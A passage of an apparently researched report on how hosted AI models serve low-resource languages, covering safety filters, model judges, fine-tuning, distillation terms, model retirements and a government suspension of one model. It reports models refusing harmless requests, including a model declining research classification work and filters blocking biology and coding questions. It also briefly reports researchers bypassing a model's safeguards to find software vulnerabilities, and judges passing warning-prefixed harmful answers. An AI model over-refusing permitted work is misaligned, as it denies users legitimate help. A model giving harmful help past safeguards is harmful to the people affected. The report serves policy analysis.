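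Safeguards also hinder research on safety in these languages. Dahir used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the models' replies, but it declined in 34 of 800 cases, 22 of them in Somali. Akinode and colleagues translated their Yoruba requests with an open-weight model, partly because proprietary models refused so many.

### Filters and judges that misread a language

Even a filter with a small error rate can block many legitimate users, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a farming advice line receives 10,000 questions, ten of them harmful, and a filter catches nine of those. If it also flags 1% of the harmless questions, it blocks about 100 legitimate questions to stop nine harmful ones. If the questions are all in Yoruba and the filter flags 5% of the harmless ones because it is less accurate in that language, it blocks about 500.

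Providers accept that their safeguards will block some harmless requests. The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the model's cybersecurity filters will do so in exchange for a wider safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change that cut biology-related hand-offs to a weaker model by about 85%. Users would see far fewer hand-offs on everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. By Anthropic's revised standard, most of the earlier hand-offs had been unnecessary. The change helped every customer at once, but customers had to wait for Anthropic to make it.

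Less evidence exists on how often filters err in low-resource languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites research in which filters designed mainly for English scored sharply lower on requests adapted to African languages. The research measured F1, which combines missed harm and wrong blocks into one number, so the lower scores could reflect more missed harm, more wrong blocks, or both. A team needs to know which before deciding whether to add a stricter filter or ask the provider for a looser one.

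Dialect can matter even when a language has plenty of text. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) presents a filter designed for Taiwanese Mandarin and argues that a filter has to learn from Taiwanese text from the start, because translated examples of harmful speech don't supply enough local knowledge. If that is true of Mandarin, a filter trained on formal Hausa may well struggle with the Hausa that people speak in the market.

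The tests often use a model as judge, which can misread the same languages. In the joint exercise, the judge disagreed with human reviewers about 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common reason was that the judge accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Swahili was among the four languages with a disagreement rate of 5% or less, so judges don't always do worse in languages with less text. But Kenyan reviewers found that the judge had missed a refusal that began with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

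Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers of each language to label five models' replies to 50 harmful requests. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, matched the majority label in 80% of cases in Swahili, 70% in Hausa, 66% in Chichewa, 61% in Yoruba, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Overall agreement was 65% for GPT-4.1 and only slightly higher for the newer judges, at 68% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for Gemini 3.5.

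These errors could change the findings. The speakers considered 26% of GPT-5.2's replies harmful, while GPT-4.1 classified 9% as harmful across the full set of requests. The 50 requests may have been harder than average, which would explain part of the difference. Human reviewers aren't perfectly consistent either. In the joint exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Even so, a provider that relies on automated judges in Yoruba or Amharic can't be sure how safe its model is.

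### Who should set the rules

Small developers can't do most of the work behind a provider's safeguards. Anthropic generated 140,000 requests for its harder tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and few teams running a farm line could afford anything similar. They would also struggle to recognise a question whose answer would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. If every customer could switch off the safeguards against that, the least careful customer would put people everywhere at risk. There is no good reason for limits on such weapons, or on the sexual abuse of children, to vary by place.

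Central rules can also protect speakers from their own governments. Anthropic tests whether its models will help profile dissidents and activists. A ministry with the power to set local rules might well permit such profiling, and might also forbid criticism of itself. *AlbanianLLMSafety* mentions a 2023 safety assessment of Chinese models whose risk categories included political sensitivity, which was absent from English tests.

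Many of a provider's judgements have no single right answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for injecting a drug and then explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic treats such detail as a failure, but health workers who run a needle exchange might consider it good advice. The law also varies between countries. The joint exercise included a request to help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the reviewers for Cantonese worked in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Norms about religion, politics and insults differ too, so a joke about a cleric can be ordinary teasing in one town and a serious offence in another.

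In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models in the joint exercise tended to refuse without a direct "no", which the reviewers attributed to local ideas of politeness. Providers can learn these norms from ordinary text, but they need speakers to tell them whether an indirect refusal is clear enough to stop someone who might otherwise mix two pesticides.

Local knowledge can also make safeguards stricter. When Akinode and colleagues rewrote 100 harmful requests to fit African settings, GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 7% in English, and from about 3% to 11% in African languages. The rewritten requests contained more names and details, so the two sets aren't equivalent. But language can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose in English. The model was apparently worse at recognising harm in requests set in Africa, such as a question about cheating in Ugandan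 school exams. Nigerian contributors to the study also wrote requests about scams that spread through religious channels and about election disinformation. People who have seen these scams are better placed than a safety team in San Francisco to decide what a filter should look for.

Speakers' influence has mostly been limited to testing. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, over 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in late 2024, in English and regional languages. Kenyan reviewers judged the Swahili answers in the joint exercise. Such tests can reveal where a provider's safeguards fail, but the provider decides whether to change them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a recent proposal to let communities define harm themselves.

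### Rules that could be local

Customers can make a hosted service stricter through their own instructions and filters, but they need the provider's permission to make it looser. A sensible division of responsibility would leave the provider in charge of limits that protect people everywhere, such as those on weapons. Communities or their developers could decide how to refuse politely, which local scams to block, what counts as an insult, and whether to give safety advice about a risky practice or refer the caller to a clinic. The provider would have to offer these choices as settings, with cautious defaults for teams that don't have time to choose.

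Filters that follow a written policy would make this easier, because a community could change the policy without training a new filter. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates two open-weight models of this kind, called gpt-oss-safeguard. The filter still has to understand the community's language. A well-written policy on pesticides won't help if the filter can't tell a Yoruba question about killing weevils from one about killing a person.

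Testing a filter or a model locally need not be expensive. Akinode and colleagues paid native speakers 50 cents to translate each request and 20 cents to label each response. At those rates, a team could translate 300 requests and have three speakers label each of one model's responses for about $330, not counting writing the requests and supervising the work. A language authority could afford to publish such a test for every model that local services use.

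Even with local settings, farmers would have no direct say, because the developer would choose the settings. A cooperative that wanted plainer advice on pesticide doses would have to persuade the developer, which would at least be easier than persuading a company on another continent.

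## What customers may change and what they may do with outputs

A developer who wants better Yoruba from a hosted model can change the model's input and can sometimes fine-tune the model. The developer can also generate Yoruba text with the model and train a separate model on it, if the provider's terms allow that.

### Five ways to adapt a hosted model

The table runs from the shallowest change to the deepest.

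| Method | What it changes | Main cost | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tone, format and the language of the reply | A few extra tokens per request | Words and grammar the model doesn't know |
| Examples in the prompt | Style and word choice in similar cases | Speakers' time, plus tokens on every request | Cases unlike the examples |
| A dictionary or grammar as context | The vocabulary and rules the model can look up | Up to a whole book of tokens per request | Rules the model misapplies |
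| Retrieval from local documents | The facts the model can draw on | Collecting, updating and searching the documents | Clumsy or wrong language in the reply |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The model's habits in every reply | Hundreds of examples, a training fee and sometimes a higher price per token | A language the model has barely seen |

No method lets a team change the tokenizer or the original training text, and the provider's filters and usage rules still apply. Only fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the answer.

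A few examples do little to improve a model's output in a language it handles poorly. *Can Uniform Meaning Representation Help GPT-4 Translate from Indigenous Languages?* (2025) cites earlier research in which five examples improved ChatGPT's translations only slightly. Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step didn't help, because it then translated word by word.

Choosing examples that resemble the request can work better. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to translate Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. For each new sentence, the researchers' software searched 20 translations that people had checked and put the most similar ones into the prompt. The best number of examples was 10 for Malay, 15 for Chinese and 20 for Tamil. The Tamil translations might have improved with more examples, since 20 was the whole collection.

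A dictionary supplies words that examples lack. The prompt in *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) contains a sentence, dictionary entries for its words and a grammatical guide with blanks. The model fills in the meaning of each word, then of each phrase, and finally of the whole sentence. If a word has several meanings, the model should choose the one that fits the grammar.

### A grammar book in the prompt

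The best-known experiment of this kind, in 2024, gave a version of Gemini an entire grammar of Kalamang, a Papuan language of Indonesia, in its prompt. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) notes that the project attracted a lot of attention because the model might in principle have learned the language's grammar by reading about it. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research found models gained mainly from the book's translated example sentences, not its explanations.

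Ravikumar and colleagues compared prompting with hosted fine-tuning for translating Kalamang, Tuatschin (a Romansh dialect of Switzerland), and Mandan (a critically endangered language of the United States) into English with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each language, they held back 500 example sentences from a published grammar as a test and tried several ways of using the rest of the book.

One approach was to fine-tune the model on the book's remaining sentences and their translations. Another was to have Gemini make more sentences first, by replacing one word in a real sentence with another from the dictionary and adjusting the grammar to fit, using rules or sections from the book. The researchers made 32 versions of this synthetic text for each language and fine-tuned a separate model on each. The versions differed in the kind of word replaced, the form of the grammatical help and the number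 of new sentences.

The table gives scores on ChrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference.

| Method | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 11.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Extracted grammar rules in the prompt | 25.3 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Sections of the grammar book in the prompt | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning on real sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
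| Fine-tuning on synthetic sentences, average | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic sentences, best of 32 | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |

For Kalamang, putting the book in the prompt worked better than every kind of fine-tuning. Any test sentences left in the sections would inflate the score, but the extracted rules did almost as well. For Tuatschin and Mandan, fine-tuning on a few hundred real sentences worked better than the book.

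Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a grammar book helps most when the model has no ability in the language. That fits Kalamang but not Mandan, in which the model also had very little ability. Mandan packs much of a sentence into a single long word, which may make a written rule harder to apply. Tuatschin resembles Romansh text that the model had probably been trained on, so fine-tuning may only have had to adapt the model to the dialect.

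Synthetic sentences beat real ones in 75% of the versions for Kalamang, 59% for Tuatschin and 16% for Mandan. The best-of-32 scores are higher than a team should expect, because the researchers chose the best version by its test score. With the most synthetic text, the Mandan model began to write grammatical notes instead of translations.

None of these translations is good enough to use, so the researchers didn't release a translation system. No native speakers judged the results. The tests covered only translation into English, while a farm line has to answer in the farmer's language. Newer models would probably score higher, but the comparison still shows that a team can't tell in advance whether its language needs a better prompt or fine-tuning.

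Including a book in every prompt can also be expensive. Google Cloud charges 30 cents per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so a 100,000-token grammar would add 3 cents to each question, or $30,000 to a million questions. Google charges a tenth of that price for text it has already stored, which would cut the bill to $3,000 plus 10 cents an hour for storage. If the team's software instead sent only the dictionary entries for the words in each question, at about 500 tokens, a million questions would cost $150.

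### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can't start new training from 6 January 2027, though their existing models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. If Digital Green still uses its fine-tuned GPT-4o mini for FarmerChat, it could keep running the model after January but not train it further.

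Customers already had few models they could fine-tune. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that only o4-mini and versions of GPT-4.1 were open to fine-tuning, and OpenAI had announced in April that it would shut down o4-mini in October.

Customers can't fine-tune Anthropic's current models through Amazon's cloud service either. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, alongside several of Amazon's Nova models and Meta's open-weight Llama models. When the Haiku service launched, AWS described Bedrock in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude.

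Google lets customers change the most. Google Cloud customers can train Gemini on sample answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or with an automatic score for each answer. A sample request in Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* names Gemini 3.5 Flash, so customers can apparently tune a fairly recent model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Google runs the training and the finished model, but customers choose the examples, the number of passes through them, how fast the model learns and the size of the adapter, a small set of added weights.

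Google suggests that fine-tuning can save money by shortening prompts. But it charges 1.5 times the normal price to run a tuned Gemini 3 model, whereas tuned Gemini 2.5 models cost the same as untuned ones. Answering a million of the farm line's questions, each with 3,000 input and 400 output tokens, would cost $8,100 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and $12,150 on a tuned version. To break even, the team would have to cut 1,800 input tokens per question, but most of the input is the forecast and the passages from manuals, which the tuned model would still need.

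Losing fine-tuning matters little to many English-speaking customers, because newer models follow instructions well enough to get the tone and format right. Speakers of a dialect like Tuatschin could lose more, because instructions can't supply a dialect's words, and the grammar book helped less with Tuatschin than fine-tuning on real sentences did.

### Six hundred requests in Hausa and Fongbe

Instead of adapting a hosted model, a team can use it to write training text. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* tested how much usable Hausa and Fongbe two hosted models would produce. The researchers wrote 150 prompts in English, 25 for each of six kinds of task:

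- creative writing, such as folktales and proverbs
- practical texts, such as letters and recipes
- definitions, word lists and other reference material
- dialogues
- texts that switch topic partway through, for example from home life to sport
- texts with strict rules, such as using no French words

They sent each prompt once per language to GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 600 requests. They counted a reply as usable if it was at least 20 tokens long and a language-identification program recognised it as Hausa or Fongbe.

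GPT-4o Mini produced about 155 usable words per request in Hausa and 57 in Fongbe, while Gemini produced 25 in Hausa and 1.4 in Fongbe. The best kind of prompt depended on the language. Prompts for practical texts yielded the most Hausa, at 205 words per request. Prompts for dialogues yielded the most Fongbe words, but GPT-4o Mini stayed in Fongbe most reliably when the prompt set strict rules. The program classified 88% of those replies as Fongbe, compared with 32% to 60% for the other kinds of prompt.

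GPT-4o Mini produced 23,192 words of usable text in Hausa and 8,574 in Fongbe for less than ten cents. The researchers expect that a substantial collection would cost under $10. However, the Fongbe count overstates the amount of Fongbe, because the program classified each reply as a whole. When it checked single sentences, it classified a quarter to two-thirds of the sentences in GPT-4o Mini's Fongbe replies as another language, depending on the task.

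The study also reports 8,478 unique Fongbe words from GPT-4o Mini. That figure matches the sum of each reply's vocabulary count, so a word that appears in 50 replies counts 50 times. The number of distinct words must be much smaller, and collecting more replies might mostly produce the same words again.

No Hausa or Fongbe speakers assessed the text, and the researchers didn't train a model on it. Speakers' judgement matters especially for Fongbe because tone marks change a word's meaning: *kó* means "harvest" and *kò* means "build". Nearly all of GPT-4o Mini's Fongbe replies contained tone marks, but the tests couldn't show whether they were correct. A farming text that confused those two words could do more harm than good as training data.

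### What a customer can find out

The researchers think Gemini did worse because it was trained on less Hausa and Fongbe text. They add that outsiders can't test this because neither OpenAI nor Google discloses how much of its training data is in each language.

Another possible explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached its output limit before writing much Hausa. The researchers limited each reply to 1,024 output tokens, and the model can use some of those tokens to reason before it answers. Anyone with an account could test this by raising the limit and sending the same prompts again.

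Most of what a customer can learn about a model comes from experiments. A team can send the same request in several languages, repeat it, vary the wording, and record the answers, delays and token counts. With enough speakers to judge the replies, the team can establish that a model performs worse in Fongbe than in French, and by how much. That is enough evidence to support a complaint or a decision to change provider.

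API access usually isn't enough to explain why a model does worse in one language than another. Suppose a model keeps slipping into French when it should write Fongbe. It may have been trained on very little Fongbe, the developers' software may have wrongly filtered out Fongbe pages as junk, or raters who read only French may have rewarded French replies. Any of these could produce the same answers, so customers couldn't reliably tell them apart, however many requests they sent.

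An auditor with the weights could examine the model's internal activity, as researchers have done with refusals in open-weight models. That might show whether the model understood the request but failed to write Fongbe. The auditor would also need records of the training data, because the weights wouldn't show which pages the developers had discarded. The study suggests repeating its tests on open-weight models with documented training text, such as BLOOM. That would help explain how such gaps arise in general, but not why Gemini has one.

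The cause makes no difference to a farmer, but it matters to a language authority with money to spend, because new recordings and texts won't help if a provider's software discards them.

### Whether a team may train on the output

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competitors. The Hausa and Fongbe study also used Google's model, so a team repeating it would have to check Google's terms too.

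A small team that uses GPT-4o Mini's Hausa text to train its own model would find it hard to tell whether that model counts as a competitor to OpenAI. A spelling checker would hardly threaten OpenAI. A Hausa translation model would do a job that people also pay OpenAI for, and a Hausa chatbot would be a direct, if tiny, alternative to ChatGPT. Ravikumar and colleagues propose using synthetic text to train small local models that don't depend on commercial APIs, but a model built to replace paid requests competes directly with the provider.

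The team would probably never face a lawsuit, but uncertainty can still stop a project, because a donor's lawyer may advise against funding it. The provider could also close the team's account. If the farm line ran on the same account, callers would lose service because of a dispute about training data. If the team could get written permission, that would remove the risk.

Publishing the text could also let a company that never agreed to OpenAI's terms train a rival model on text from OpenAI's model without breaking a contract. The researchers said they would release their text under CC BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they give credit. The researchers' own account would still be subject to OpenAI's terms.

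### The providers' case

Providers restrict distillation so they can recover the cost of training, which can run to hundreds of millions of dollars. A rival that paid for a few million of a model's answers and trained on them could copy much of its ability, avoid most of that cost and charge less. If that became normal, companies would have less reason to train expensive models, including the ones that small language communities share. A copy may also lack safeguards, because the provider's filters aren't copied along with the answers.

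The dispute became international in 2026. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

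Google itself sells a form of distillation. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* explains how to train a smaller model, such as Llama 3.1, on a larger one's outputs. So the objection must be to who uses distillation, with whose model and for what purpose, rather than to the technique.

*Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* makes the opposing case that communities have to pay for knowledge the models learned partly from those communities' own texts. A clause that also stops them from training on the outputs looks one-sided. This is a good argument for sharing the benefits, but it doesn't address the providers' point about recovering their costs.

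### An exception for low-resource languages

A provider could let customers train models on its outputs in certain languages. The amount of text need not be large. At the study's prices, ten million usable words would cost about $30, so the provider would lose almost no revenue by allowing this.

However, an exception for any text in a low-resource language would be too broad. A rival could have the model solve mathematics problems in Hausa and train its own model on the solutions, which would keep much of the skill in English because abilities carry over between languages. A limit on volume wouldn't fully prevent this, since Google Cloud's advice implies that a few hundred good examples can change how a model behaves. Hausa also has enough speakers that a provider may hope to sell to them.

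A narrower exception looks workable. The provider could publish a list of languages and permit products such as translation, speech recognition and spelling tools, but not general chatbots. Teams would register, describe the model and stay below a yearly limit. Anthropic already vets life-science laboratories before it loosens some filters for them, so a large provider should be able to check a few dozen language projects. Publication is the hardest question, because a team that releases its text can't control what others train on it. A provider might allow teams to publish the finished model but not the text.

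Such permission would help some languages much more than others. The program recognised all of GPT-4o Mini's Hausa replies as Hausa, so a Hausa team could plausibly get useful training text once speakers had checked the replies. A Fongbe team would get a mixture of Fongbe, French and English with uncertain tone marks, and might spend longer correcting it than writing its own text.

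## How access can change or end

A team's prompts, examples and test results are specific to one hosted model, and the team can lose that model. The provider can retire it, change its behaviour without telling users, or stop serving customers in certain countries or with certain owners. A government can also order the provider to cut customers off.

### Retirement on the provider's schedule

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to make room for new ones. The table gives the rules that three large providers publish.

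| Provider | Rule for retiring a model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, or less if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models |
| Google Cloud | Announces the date after releasing the next stable version, and blocks new access one month before retirement |

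Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model. Claude Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November 2026 and will be retired no earlier than 9 November 2027, so a farm line that adopted it now could rely on it for about a year. These dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic runs, and others, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own.

OpenAI doesn't always give the notice its policy promises. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. Fine-tuned versions stop on the same day, including Digital Green's, if FarmerChat still uses it. OpenAI's older text-to-speech models stop on 6 January and its hosted Whisper speech recogniser on 26 February. A phone service that used one of these language models, an older text-to-speech model and hosted Whisper would have to replace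 all three within about seven weeks.

Many developers miss such deadlines. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined 3,933 changes to open-source software that named a model already shut down. After correcting for changes that weren't real migrations, Kim estimates that 82% of moves to a new model came after the old one had stopped. Only 9% of these late fixes came within a week of the shutdown, and 55% within three months. Some applications hid the failure from their own developers. For example, one dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" to everything. A farm line could similarly play an apology in Yoruba to every caller for weeks while its team assumed the phone network was at fault.

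Late changes didn't always mean a service had broken. Human coders judged that 40% of them repaired a working product, while 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of a fault. Some of those applications may have had no users at the time.

Longer notice probably helps, but it is hard to say how much. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring models, and about 89% of moves away from them came late. OpenAI gave a full year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building chatbots, and 13% of moves came late. But it gave six months' notice for a preview of GPT-4 with vision, and 97% of moves came late. Across 13 retirements, the link between notice and lateness falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Kim's other estimate is far more precise, but it counts thousands of code changes as separate evidence when they concern the same few retirements.

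### What a replacement costs in a small language

Changing the code is usually easy. The median application that only sent prompts needed six new lines, though fine-tuned applications needed nearly 700. Small incompatibilities can add work. For example, Anthropic's newer models reject the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary. A replacement can also cost more at the same list price, as Opus 4.7 did after its tokenizer changed.

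Most of the work in replacing a model is finding out whether the new one is good enough. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million customer-support questions a month. Verint has had to replace models about once a year. For this service, it tested 11 candidates on 451 questions and used another model to judge the answers.

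The judge made mistakes, so three people first assessed 146 answers to measure how often. On Verint's own questions, the best judge accepted about 90% of correct answers but also 38% of wrong ones. Casey and colleagues corrected for this with a Bayesian method that also tracks uncertainty. A simpler version of the correction is

c = (a − f) / (t − f),

where a is the share of all answers the judge accepts, t the share of correct answers it accepts, f the share of wrong answers it accepts, and c the true share of correct answers. If the judge accepts 75% of a model's answers, about 71% are really correct.

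The correction works badly when the judge is weak in the language, as Akinode and colleagues found GPT-4.1 to be in Yoruba. Suppose a judge accepts 75% of correct Yoruba answers and 55% of wrong ones. If it accepts 65% of the old model's answers and 67% of the new one's, the formula gives true accuracies of 50% and 60%. The correction has turned a two-point difference, which could easily be chance, into a ten-point difference. With Verint's judge, the corrected difference would be less than four points. The team also needs speakers to measure t and f.

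A team could instead have speakers judge every answer. Comparing three candidate models on 300 questions, with three speakers per answer, would take 2,700 judgements. These would cost $540 at the 20 cents per label that Akinode and colleagues paid, and would take 90 hours at two minutes each. Yoruba has enough speakers to make that manageable within 60 days. A service in ten languages would need 900 hours, and some of its reviewers would have to know both farming and a language such as Kanuri. An agronomist would also probably charge more than 20 cents to judge an answer about a pesticide dose.

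Prompts may need less rework than developers fear. Verint's old prompt worked well on most of the candidate models, and tailoring it to one of them brought no clear overall improvement. Two models failed because they couldn't reliably produce the required format. But even Verint, which has dozens of corporate customers, cited the number of languages in each model's training data and a published translation test as evidence that its final choices covered the languages it needed. That would be weak evidence for a language with little training data.

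### When the newer model is worse

Newer models are usually better in low-resource languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation and grammar, found that average translation scores for these languages rose from 0.33 among the earliest models to 0.51 among later ones, with the best recent models reaching about 0.74. But it compared different models, not successive versions of one service. In Nepali, the grammar scores of individual models varied widely at every release date.

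The measured declines in particular languages, such as GPT-5's in Arabic and French and Grok 4.3's on safety in Amharic, have mostly been small. But a model can improve on average and still make new mistakes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge whether search results were relevant. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. Llama 3 got wrong 21.8% of the judgements that Llama 3.1 got right, so the upgrade was still worthwhile overall. The study doesn't break these figures down by language. On a farm advice line, though, even a few new mistakes could include a wrong answer about mixing pesticides.

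The most detailed complaint about a single language comes from a company that runs telephone agents in Romanian. In the forum thread *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents*, the company reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's listed replacement for the voice model it used spoke worse Romanian and invented facts. The new model told a patient that a clinic had a neurology department when it had none. The company said it had chosen the old model after thousands of hours of testing, and that a stronger OpenAI model cost about three times as much, which was more than its customers would pay.

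This is one customer's account, without published transcripts, and Romanian has far more text than Yoruba. The dates, however, are on record. The old model was due to stop on 23 July. On 20 July, OpenAI announced that the replacement would stop on 20 January 2027, so a company that switched models on the last possible day would have had to start planning another switch immediately.

### Changes under the same name

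A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists likely changes, including further training, a new system prompt, replacement by a smaller distilled model, and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money).

Willison (2023) quotes an OpenAI employee who said, "The API does not just change without us telling you." OpenAI does announce some changes. In February 2026 it changed the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, and in June, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it pointed the name "chat-latest" at a newer model. Customers who want stability are supposed to request a dated version.

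Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to check such promises. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" to a hosted model and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so they compared one day's average with the next day's and flagged only large differences. Monitoring one model this way costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

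Researchers monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was in OpenAI's 19 services, which supports the company's assurance, although a version of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure did appear to change. Thirty-four of the 37 involved open-weight models hosted by other companies, so a team that rents such a model shouldn't assume it will stay the same. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details when asked.

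The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, as 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter did. It also doesn't show whether the Yoruba got worse, so a team would still have to repeat some of its Yoruba questions after each alarm. Customers continue to report changes that nobody has confirmed. In *Regression in Realtime API Model Behavior*, one customer says that a dated OpenAI voice model began handling the same data inconsistently in January 2026, after the period that Chauvin and colleagues covered.

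### Countries and owners that a provider excludes

Providers also decide where they sell. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China and other places it didn't serve about two weeks' notice that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from places it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Under that rule, a Chinese phone maker's Nigerian subsidiary couldn't use Claude to build a Hausa assistant, even if every user was Nigerian. Most speakers of Tibetan and Uyghur live in China, so location restrictions shut out most of the developers likely to build for them.

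Access can also be limited because a model isn't offered in every region. Verint needed a model it could run in several parts of the world, partly because customers' data had to stay in their region. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the most accurate answers of Verint's final candidates, but it was unavailable in three of the four regions outside the United States that Casey and colleagues list. Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model available in all four.

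### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

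CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown. But Anthropic couldn't reliably check customers' nationality as requests came in, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

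The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the bypass was narrow, the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. It argued that if governments recalled models for such findings, all new releases would essentially stop. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It had an obvious commercial interest in that argument. Its later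 tests do support the narrower point about capability, because every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited a little longer.

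The model came back with tighter safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the filter as part of an agreement with the government and mentions users' complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, share information about serious bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

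The case shows that a hosted model can become unavailable within hours for reasons unrelated to most of its customers. The usual notice periods offered no protection. OpenAI's policy explicitly exempts safety and compliance cases, and Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice couldn't override a government order.

Neither Anthropic's statements nor the legal and press accounts of the Fable 5 case mention harm to a service in a low-resource language. Serious harm to speakers seems unlikely, since Fable 5 had been out for three days and a farm line would normally use a cheaper model. An order against a small model that had been in use for a year would do much more damage. The government would seem to have less reason to restrict such a model, although Haiku 4.5's success with the same code makes that less reassuring.

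A more selective order could have been worse for these communities. The US government regards most of the speakers and developers in this debate as foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a Yoruba team in Lagos would have lost Fable 5 while American customers kept it, and far fewer influential people would have pressed for its return. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider whether they need nationality-based controls, which would make such an order easier to carry out.

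### Ways to keep a service running

Developers can guard against losing access by using more than one provider, which would help if one retired a model or received an order of its own. In June, even a second Anthropic model would have been enough. When a provider retired a model, however, only 8% of moves in Kim's data went to a different provider, while another 16% added a second one alongside the first.

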